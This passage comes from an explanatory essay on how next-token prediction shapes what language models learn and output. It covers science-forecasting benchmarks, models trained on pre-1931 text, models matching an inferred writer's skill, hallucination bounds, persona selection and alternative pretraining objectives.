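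The studies may have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues looked for memorised passages by comparing each model's perplexity on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrank it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict is probably memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench summaries did not. This check can miss a text that the model trained on only once. When the researchers knew what was in the training data, scientific articles from it scored about the same as articles that weren't in it. Better evidence against memorisation is that the models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, although early drafts of the older studies had had more time to reach the training data.

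The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences that contained the result. They did worse when the researchers replaced some of the other sentences with sentences from different studies in the same subfield. The models were therefore using information about the particular study, not just picking the more natural-sounding sentence.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also do very well on BrainBench. This may seem to undermine the idea that the models predict results from methods, since a reversed summary puts the results first. But the probability of a whole text doesn't depend on the order in which a perfect predictor processes it:

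P(methods) × P(result | methods) = P(result) × P(methods | result)

The probability of a study's methods and result together equals the probability of the methods times the probability of the result given the methods. It also equals the probability of the result times the probability of the methods given the result. BrainBench therefore measures how well a model can judge whether a result fits the rest of a study, which is useful for forecasting but easier than suggesting the result unprompted. The researchers who wrote the summaries also knew their results when they wrote the background, and may have included hints without meaning to.

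The models were compared with individual people. If neuroscientists make different mistakes from one another, a vote among them would probably have scored higher than 63%. People and models also differed in which studies they found hard, with a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. This suggests that a neuroscientist and a model could do better together. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studies such combinations on 100 BrainBench cases in which GPT-4 had written the false version. The models' lead over people was smaller on these cases but still clear.

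*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark with broader questions about the future of science. The benchmark has several kinds of question, based on 4,760 advances in eight disciplines from January 2024 to March 2026. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on advances that appeared after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 is older than the OpenAI model in Desai's study.

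| Task | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of four approaches will work | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 49% right | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering "no" |
| Predict when an advance will appear | Half of its dates at least 6.5 months too late | |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | |

The model could often recognise the right approach but rarely came up with it. Its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that succeeded. None of the six models did much better than guessing on the yes-or-no questions.

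These questions are a poor test of foresight, however. GPT-5.4 was right only 50% of the time even on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have learned about. The questions also make a sensible forecaster look too pessimistic, because they cover only advances that happened. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That is true of most specific findings, but this one was on the list because it had appeared. Predicted dates can also look too pessimistic, since advances that took longer than expected or never happened could not be included.

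BrainBench avoids this problem because both versions of a summary describe a study that took place. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that models are good at choosing the most likely of a few outcomes and weaker at coming up with what scientists will do next.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can control what a model learns about events after a certain date by training it from scratch on text from before that date. This is useful to economists testing whether a model can forecast share prices. If a model trained on recent text "predicts" share prices from a 2015 news report, it may have learned from later text what happened to the company.

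*DatedGPT* (2026) measured this effect with 12 small models, each trained on about 100 billion tokens, with cutoff years from 2013 to 2024. In a test of financial forecasts, models that could have learned about later events earned an extra 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation compared with models that couldn't. Models without this advantage can still forecast to some extent. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that portfolios based on such models' forecasts had strong average returns. The models didn't necessarily forecast better than investors, because high returns can also be a reward for taking risks. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes what remains after removing leaked information as a conservative lower limit on how accurate forecasts can be.

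Other teams have chosen much earlier cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave the model, talkie, short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured its loss. The loss was higher for events after 1930, rose most for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

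*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-weight model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. TypewriterLM's loss also rose around its cutoff, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed roughly level over the centuries.

A higher loss on later events partly reflects the unfamiliar names and modern language in the descriptions, as well as limited foresight. The TypewriterLM team showed how much language can matter by rewriting part of a common-sense test in nineteenth-century style. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A better test of foresight would pair each real event with a false one described in similar words, as BrainBench does with study results.

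Most of the predictions talkie makes in answer to people's questions are wrong. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Many people in 1930 would have said the same, and a model trained to predict their writing is likely to reproduce their expectations.

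Talkie's most interesting successes are in programming. Levine and colleagues showed it a few programs in Python, which was created decades after its training cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. In one case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the program that decodes it. The solution only changes a plus sign to a minus sign, but the model had to treat decoding as the reverse of encoding. All its other solutions were also one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Models trained with the same amount of computing power on modern web text, which includes programs, did far better.

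Even these models contain some leaked information. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the current version has some information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM correctly answered a question about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its developers traced this to an archive that dates a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of old journals had passed the filter. When they tested the model on events after its cutoff, it correctly described and dated only 0.1% of them, but it did so for only 6% of earlier events, so the low figure may partly reflect poor recall in general.

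Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view, provided nothing about the theory had leaked into the training data. Current models are too weak for a failure to mean much. On the original version of the common-sense test, talkie scores about 50%, roughly the same as a 2019 model with an eighth as many weights.

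*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a related model, was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay. Even if it explained them well, this would not show that prediction alone had produced the ability, since reinforcement learning may have contributed. The developer also chose the observations knowing which ones had led to new physics, an advantage physicists in 1900 didn't have.

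Levine's team estimates that there are well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model's failures would be more informative, but it would still be far weaker than the models that can now identify a reviewer from a single unpublished review.

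## Why does a model often perform below what it has learned?

Models trained on old text fail mainly because they have learned too little. But a network can also give a bad answer even when it has learned a better one. Next-token prediction rewards a network for accurately predicting what a writer will write next, including mistakes, so a network that infers from the context that the writer is unskilled should predict unskilled work.

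### Matching the writer's skill

The mixture equation for writers also applies to levels of skill. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 10% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40%. Before any code appears, the best prediction is a 25% chance of a bug in each function. After three buggy functions in the same file, the odds are 64 to 1 that the programmer is careless, and the prediction rises to almost 40%. After three correct functions, it falls to about 17%. Code sampled from these predictions will have bugs at the same rates, even though the network has also learned how careful programmers write. The network can therefore produce mistakes that it could have avoided, like the actress in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, who plays a character's errors without sharing them.

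Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Before each of 158 short problems, they put three solved examples, which were either all correct or each contained a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model, as expected if larger models are better at inferring a programmer's skill. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

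Buggy examples might simply confuse a model because they are unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code in the training data contains plenty of similar bugs. In other settings, though, confusion or inattention can sharply lower performance. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a program that someone else had begun. They succeeded 41% to 55% of the time when the beginning was sound, and 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug. In 90% of cases the models' usual completions stayed the same, so they had not reacted to the bug. A model that was lowering its skill to match the writer's would have changed its completions.

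Models also write bugs when the prompt contains no buggy code. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models produced known bugs more often than the fixes for them, even where the fixes were more common in the training data. The test used only bugs that someone had eventually found and fixed, which may have biased it towards bugs that models readily produce.

### Chess players of every strength

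Chess allows a cleaner test because ratings measure skill directly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer with 50 million weights to predict the text of 16 million online games, without giving it the players' ratings. A linear probe on the trained network distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 91% accuracy, compared with 69% for a probe on an untrained network.

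This network won 70% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, but only 17% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random moves lowered the network's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicted weaker moves. To test whether this estimate affected its play, Karvonen found a direction in the activations that separated strong players' games from weak players' games, and added it to the activations while the network played. The win rate after random openings rose to 43%. In ordinary games it rose only from 70% to 72%, so the network had already been playing those at close to its full strength. The change reversed about half of the drop after random openings, and the unusual positions may account for the rest.

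Another chess transformer, Maia-2, takes the players' ratings as part of its input and predicts what people with those ratings would play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. To find out whether a low rating removes information from the network or changes how the network uses it, they fitted linear probes for 172 facts about a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

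The team then retrained only the last layer, which converts the activations into a choice of move. The table shows how often Maia-2 found the best move in positions it had not trained on.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14% | 83% |
| 1200–1399 | 44% | 85% |
| 1400–1599 | 62% | 87% |
| 1600–1799 | 78% | 88% |
| 1800–1999 | 89% | 91% |

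Retraining could have taught the last layer something new about low-rated play, so the team also trained a last layer only on activations from the highest rating. With that layer, Maia-2 still found the best move 80% of the time at the lowest ratings. Most of what it needed for the better move was therefore available while it played like a beginner. However, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of fact, and these layers did poorly on positions that depended on other facts. The facts also describe only the current position, not plans several moves long. Finally, a language model may work differently, because it has no input for skill as explicit as Maia-2's.

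### When a model reads its own mistakes

A language model's mistakes can make its later answers worse, because its earlier answers become part of the text it continues. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without one.

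Part of the decline came from the length of the text. To measure the effect of the mistakes themselves, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old error didn't make later answers wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more and were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, got worse as the researchers added errors.

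Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and describe it as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. The experiment can't show whether the network infers that its earlier answers came from a careless calculator or just continues the pattern in them. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that a written counter, which only goes up by one, stays accurate where the running total fails.

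Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their developers had trained them to reason this way with reinforcement learning, which may have made them less likely to continue whatever text came before. A simpler explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer to their old answers, and removing the old answers from the input also helped models that didn't reason. Self-conditioning is therefore probably a bigger problem for models that answer immediately.

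### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Prediction can favour a wrong answer even when the context contains no mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because it is likely in the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

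The largest models were generally the least truthful. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Their main explanation is that larger models learn their training text better, and that text contains many superstitions. A small model may avoid a superstition only because it hasn't learned it.

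There are two other possible explanations, but neither can be the whole reason. The scoring counted "No comment" as true, and small models gave more answers that contained little information. But larger models also did worse on a version that compared the probabilities they gave to ready-made true and false answers, which left no room for evasion. The researchers had also filtered over half of the test's questions, keeping only those that the largest GPT-3 didn't consistently get right, which made the test unusually hard for that model. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend and played no part in the filtering. On similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception, larger models did better, as usual.

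Lin and colleagues predicted that training models with objectives other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making them larger would. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. The 2021 trend therefore reflects training by imitation alone and is a poor guide to how today's assistants change with size.

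### Truthfulness as a trait of the writer

Few writers are right about everything, so it is unclear how a network could learn to be truthful in general. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful writers resemble one another in other ways, such as a formal style. A network can then group them into a type of writer, or persona, and apply it to topics on which it has seen few reliable sources.

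Researchers tested the idea on Alpaca, an early assistant model. They trained it further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as true before this training and 74% after. When they trained it on false answers instead, the figure fell to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions didn't make it more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. A probe could also predict with moderate accuracy whether the model's answer would be true, using only the network's activations on the question. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

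The gain may come partly from the test itself, since the right answer to many TruthfulQA questions is "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of true answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that one persona governs falsehoods on many topics is therefore stronger than the evidence for a similar truthful persona.

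Joshi and colleagues then used artificial data to test where such a persona comes from. Four imaginary writers produced equations with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. In one dataset, two writers nearly always used the true meanings and the other two nearly always used the false ones. In another, each writer was reliable about different operators. Probes predicted truthfulness on new operators better for networks trained on the first dataset. A general notion of truthfulness therefore seems to depend on training data that includes writers who are reliable across topics.

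### Why a calibrated predictor makes things up

Models also hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods that nobody has written, such as an invented date of birth. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good prediction leads to some hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors.

No rule can predict arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 true reports of people's lunches, and 500 of them appear only once. To estimate the chance that the next report will be new, we can remove each report in turn and check whether the other 999 contain a copy. For 500 of the reports they don't, so the next report has about a 50% chance of being new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

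A predictor is calibrated if things to which it gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. A calibrated predictor must therefore give about half of its probability to lunch reports that weren't in its training text. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false than true, because there are countless lunches that the stranger didn't have. So when it generates lunch reports, nearly half of them will be false:

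rate of hallucination ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small when there is a lot of training text and false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is vastly more likely than the rest.

A plausible guess can be a good prediction even if it is false. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, although a whole sentence built from such suggestions would probably describe something that never happened. The network may even have learned that it lacks the answer. If it assigns equal probability to 365 possible birthdays, that distribution expresses complete uncertainty, but sampling picks one date and the reader gets a confident statement.

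The bound doesn't apply to facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published articles, or to facts that follow a rule, such as sums. When models invent references or get sums wrong, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity. The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can avoid it by giving up calibration. OpenAI found that post-training GPT-4 reduced hallucination but made the model's probabilities less accurate.

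### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training can reduce hallucination, but assistants still make things up. Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They attribute the hallucination that remains after post-training to the way developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so the best strategy is always to guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

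They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to lose a point by answering, so it should decline.

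Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers. It also reports how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't get right. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, came next with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, 79%, but its rate of wrong guesses was not among the three lowest.

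Knowing more doesn't by itself lower the rate, because the rate excludes questions the model gets right. A low rate also isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But a rate of 4% shows that a model can decline nearly all the questions it can't answer, so pretraining doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable.

### Does it help to ask for an expert?

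If a model matches the skill of the writer it infers, naming a skilled writer should improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, naming "Professor Smith" made GPT-3's answers more truthful. But Lin and colleagues found that their prompts had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. With the best prompt, only 21% of answers were both, and nearly two thirds of the true answers gave little or no information. Naming the professor made the answers more cautious but not noticeably more knowledgeable.

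*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without an expert role on 1,140 open-ended questions. The role was either a generic expert in the field or the most suitable of 38 specific roles. Roles helped most with requests for advice, and in medicine and psychology, where readers benefit from a structured answer that explains the risks. Prompts without a role did better on questions asking for an explanation in finance, law, science or technology. The study concludes that a role mainly changes the character of an answer and doesn't make the model generally more capable.

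A stated rating has a far larger effect on Maia-2, probably because its training paired each player's moves with the right rating. Web pages carry no such label, and a page presented as the work of a world-class expert may not be. Chen and colleagues suggested labeling the code in the training data by quality, so that users could later ask for the best code. Post-training is probably another reason that naming an expert in a prompt has less effect on a language model. If a post-trained model already assigns a 95% probability to the writer being careful and competent, naming an expert can raise that by at most five percentage points.

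Asking a model to show less skill doesn't work reliably either. Jiao and colleagues cite studies in which language models meant to play novices kept reasoning like experts. This fits the finding that models can recognise individual writers much better than they can imitate them.

### How post-training settles on one character

Scott Alexander argued in *janus simulators* in January 2023 that a network remains a simulator after post-training, but simulates only one character, the Assistant, if people reward it for helpful, harmless and honest answers. In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic developed a similar idea, the persona selection model, in which a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and post-training selects and refines one of them. They point out that Claude often appears to express frustration when a task goes badly, although nobody explicitly trained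 it to. *R²A* (2026) expresses the idea as an equation of the same form as the mixture of writers, with personas in place of writers. Post-training would then work largely by raising the probability of the Assistant.

Some evidence from inside networks supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took copies of a model saved early in pretraining and found directions in their activations that correspond to character traits. Adding these directions to the finished assistant's activations still strengthened the traits, so post-training had kept the directions and changed how strongly the model expressed them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model moves from its default character and found that limiting certain activations can reduce this drift during a conversation.

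Choosing one character makes a model worse at tasks that call for many. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. In one task, each model answered many times as a member of the public, and the researchers compared the spread of its answers with the real survey. In the other, the model estimated what percentage of people had chosen each answer. The table gives the results for the largest pair, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights. The error measures how far the model's percentages would have to shift along the scale of answers to match the survey, so lower is better. Giving every answer the same share would produce an error of 0.58.

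| Model | Error when answering as individuals | Error when estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Post-trained | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The post-trained model was better than the base model at estimating what the public thinks but worse at answering as individual members of the public, so its answers did not show the full range of opinion it had information about. Across the three pairs, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another in wording than the base models' answers, even though the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to increase variety. Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to roughly twice their true size, whereas base models shrank them to about 70%.

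Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as the Assistant playing a member of the public, and that using one character for every role removes much of the variety in its answers. They also offer a simpler explanation that doesn't involve characters, which is that post-training makes all output more predictable. To decide between the two, researchers would have to find the stage of post-training at which the variety disappears and check whether the different roles pass through a shared representation of the Assistant. Researchers can't yet repeat the comparison on the strongest models because their developers don't release the base versions.

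## What changes when the training objective changes?

Post-training can change how much of what a model has learned appears in its output. Developers can also change what the model learns by training it on a different task with the same text or by rewarding something other than prediction.

The choice between prediction tasks would matter little for a perfect predictor, because its next-token probabilities multiply to give the right probability for every whole document, and the answers to other prediction tasks follow from those. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so what they learn depends on which predictions they are trained to make.

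### Filling gaps

One alternative is to hide some tokens and have the network predict them from the text on both sides:

loss = average of −log₂ q(hidden token | visible tokens)

Google's BERT (2018) learned by predicting about 15% of the tokens in each passage. When a model trained this way fills a gap in the middle of a short detective story, its input may already include the ending, so it gets more practice at inferring a clue from the culprit than at inferring the culprit from the clues. The main disadvantage is that each pass scores only the hidden tokens, whereas next-token prediction scores all of them. Filling a few gaps also prepares a model poorly for writing a page from scratch.

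Diffusion extends the idea to gaps of every size. In the usual version for text, the training program picks a share s between 0 and 1 at random, hides each token with probability s, and divides the loss by s so that lightly and heavily hidden passages count equally:

loss = average over s of (1/s) × Σ −log₂ q(hidden token | visible tokens)

The network generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling in several at a time. It can fill the easiest gaps first, so on a star graph it could in principle start next to the goal and work backwards, which avoids the difficult first step.

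Filling several gaps at once is fast but can produce mismatches. Suppose a sentence needs the name of a city, and New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. If the program samples both words at once, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, even though the network's probability for each word is correct. Filling one gap at a time avoids this but is slower.

### Predicting further ahead

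Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, kept the usual left-to-right order but had the network predict the next n tokens at once:

loss = −Σ [log₂ q₁(next token) + log₂ q₂(token after that) + … + log₂ qₙ(nth token ahead)]

In multi-token prediction, the network has a shared body and n output sections, each of which predicts the token at a different distance ahead. Every prediction depends only on the text so far. This makes it useful to compute information about later tokens early, because the network has to predict them without seeing the true tokens in between.

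A 13-billion-parameter model trained on code to predict several tokens at once solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP than a next-token model of the same size. The smallest models did worse with this objective. Among 7-billion-parameter models, predicting four tokens generally worked best, and raised the share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%.

The gain was much larger when the tokens were single bytes, roughly one letter each. Predicting eight bytes at a time raised the same score from 19.3% to 32.3%. The next letter of a half-finished word is usually easy to guess, so a network that predicts only one byte at a time is rarely trained on anything harder.

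The results on ordinary language were mixed. Networks that predicted two tokens did no better on multiple-choice tests than networks that predicted one, and those that predicted four did slightly worse. The two-token network was ahead on school mathematics problems after 200 billion tokens of training but behind after 500 billion.

A network could also predict its own next internal state instead of a token. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, analyses this loss:

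loss = average of |f(current state) − next state|²

Here f is a learned function, and each state is a list of numbers. The loss rewards states that contain the information needed to compute the next state, much like a belief state. But the network can trivially reduce the loss to zero by producing the same state whatever the text says, and it can then predict tokens no better than their overall frequencies allow. Developers therefore need to combine this loss with something that ties the state to the text, such as the ordinary token loss.

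Perfect next-token predictions don't guarantee that a network can run its internal states forward accurately. This matters for newer systems that reason by feeding those states back into the network without writing tokens. In one of Hong's examples, the average squared error grows from 1 after one step to about 4.3 after eight. Hong's results are proofs about what a low loss does and doesn't guarantee, and they include no measured gains in a language model.

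### Telling the network the source

An ordinary network has to infer who is writing. If the training text stated the source, the network might learn more, or it might stop making that inference.

A label naming a document's source saves an ideal predictor at most the few bits needed to identify that source, but it can have a larger effect on what a real network learns. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They scored the model only on its predictions of the document's text.

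A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with labels averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The difference is small and comes from single training runs, but there were gains across four model sizes and three text collections. Perplexity was 13.3 with labels and 13.2 without, so the labelled model did better on the tests despite predicting text slightly worse.

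Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well, so the labels only needed to show which documents came from the same place. Real names also let users ask for a kind of source. Putting the name of a trivia website before common-sense questions raised the labelled network's score from 55% to 61%, while the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 54%. Across all ten tests, suitable names helped the labelled network by 0.5 points and the ordinary network by 0.1.

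The last 10% of training was essential. A network that had labels throughout scored only 50.3% when tested without them, which suggests that it had come to depend on them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied labels further using artificial text. Each document followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices. For some networks, half of the training documents began with labels for some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave every network the start of an unlabelled document and measured how often it completed the document grammatically.

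| Choices labelled in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Probes of the networks' activations suggested why. After five tokens, the probes recovered the grammar much better from the network trained without labels than from those trained with three or five labels, where they did about as well as chance. After 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared. All the networks had almost the same average loss on unlabelled text, even though they differed greatly in how quickly they identified the grammar.

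A label at the start of a document therefore reduces the incentive to infer the source. A label at the end increases it, because the network has to predict the label from the text. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a network needed 60 billion tokens with detailed labels at the start, or 80 billion with labels at the end, to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Broad categories at the start didn't help. The method has since spread to large models, including *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which was pretrained on text labelled by type, language, domain and source.

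### Supplying the writer's missing thoughts

Labels state who wrote a text but not how the writer worked it out. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the writer's unwritten reasoning as a latent variable:

P(passage) = Σ P(thought) × P(passage | thought)

This applies the mixture-of-writers idea to thoughts instead of writers. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage in a collection of mathematical web pages. They then trained a 1.1-billion-weight model on the pages and these thoughts together, using ordinary next-token prediction.

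| Training text | Score on MATH, a test of competition problems |
|---|---|
| The same 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh web pages | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| Original pages with separate thoughts | 25.4% |

GPT-4o-mini was a much stronger model, so part of the gain came from copying its mathematics. In a second experiment, the small model started with some of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then wrote its own. It proposed four thoughts for each passage and chose one at random, with weights given by

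weight = P(thought and passage) / Q(thought | passage)

P is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage. Q is the probability that the model proposes the thought after processing the passage. A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible before the passage is seen and makes the passage likely. A thought that merely repeats the passage is easy to propose afterwards but unlikely beforehand, so it gets a low weight. The model improved for at least three rounds of writing thoughts and training on them. The method doesn't check whether the writer had these thoughts, and a derivation the writer never considered can work equally well.

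Other methods use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that helps with prediction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) had a model reason in writing before naming the next token, with a reward of 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics solutions, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the original model answering immediately. The original model had already learned to reason in post-training, and the new training used only 4,428 mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show what this objective would do in place of ordinary pretraining.

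This reward also differs from cross-entropy in that it favours finding the most likely token and gives no credit for knowing how common the alternatives are. Suppose 60% of writers would put "colour" in a certain place and 40% would put "color". A model that always answers "colour" gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that gives the two answers in their true proportions gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52.

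Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, kept the probabilities. Their reward for a thought is

reward = log₂ q(true next token | text and thought) − log₂ q′(true next token | text)

where q′ comes from a slightly older version of the network that predicts without a thought. A thought that raises the true token's probability from 1/8 to 1/2 earns 2 bits. A base model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science tests after this training, compared with 30.9% after ordinary further pretraining on the same text. Nearly all of the difference was in science, where the ordinary training had lowered the model's scores. In mathematics the lead was only one point. After identical post-training, the overall lead shrank from about five points to less than three.

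Both rewards still depend on what a person wrote. If a pupil wrote 47 + 38 = 75 in their homework, *RLP* gives a negative reward to a thought that correctly arrives at 85, because that thought makes the next token, 75, less likely.

### Copying moves or learning their value

In chess, researchers can change what a network predicts while keeping the positions the same. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from games between people on Lichess and used Stockfish to label them in three ways. Some networks learned to predict Stockfish's best move, others its estimate of the chance of winning from the current position, and others its estimate of that chance for each legal move. The researchers divided the chance of winning into intervals so that they could treat it like a token, and trained all the networks with versions of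 cross-entropy.

The networks, each with 9 million weights, then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, relative to the network that copied moves. A player rated 250 points higher than its opponent can expect to score about 80%.

| What the network predicted | Same 1 million games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after each legal move | +492 | +252 |
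| Chance of winning from the position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 0 | 0 |

Each position supplies a value for every legal move, about 30 on average, so the first network had roughly 30 times as many examples as the others from the same games. The extra examples account for its lead over the second network, because that lead disappeared when all three networks had 40 million examples. They don't account for the copier's weakness, because it had as many examples as the second network in both comparisons.

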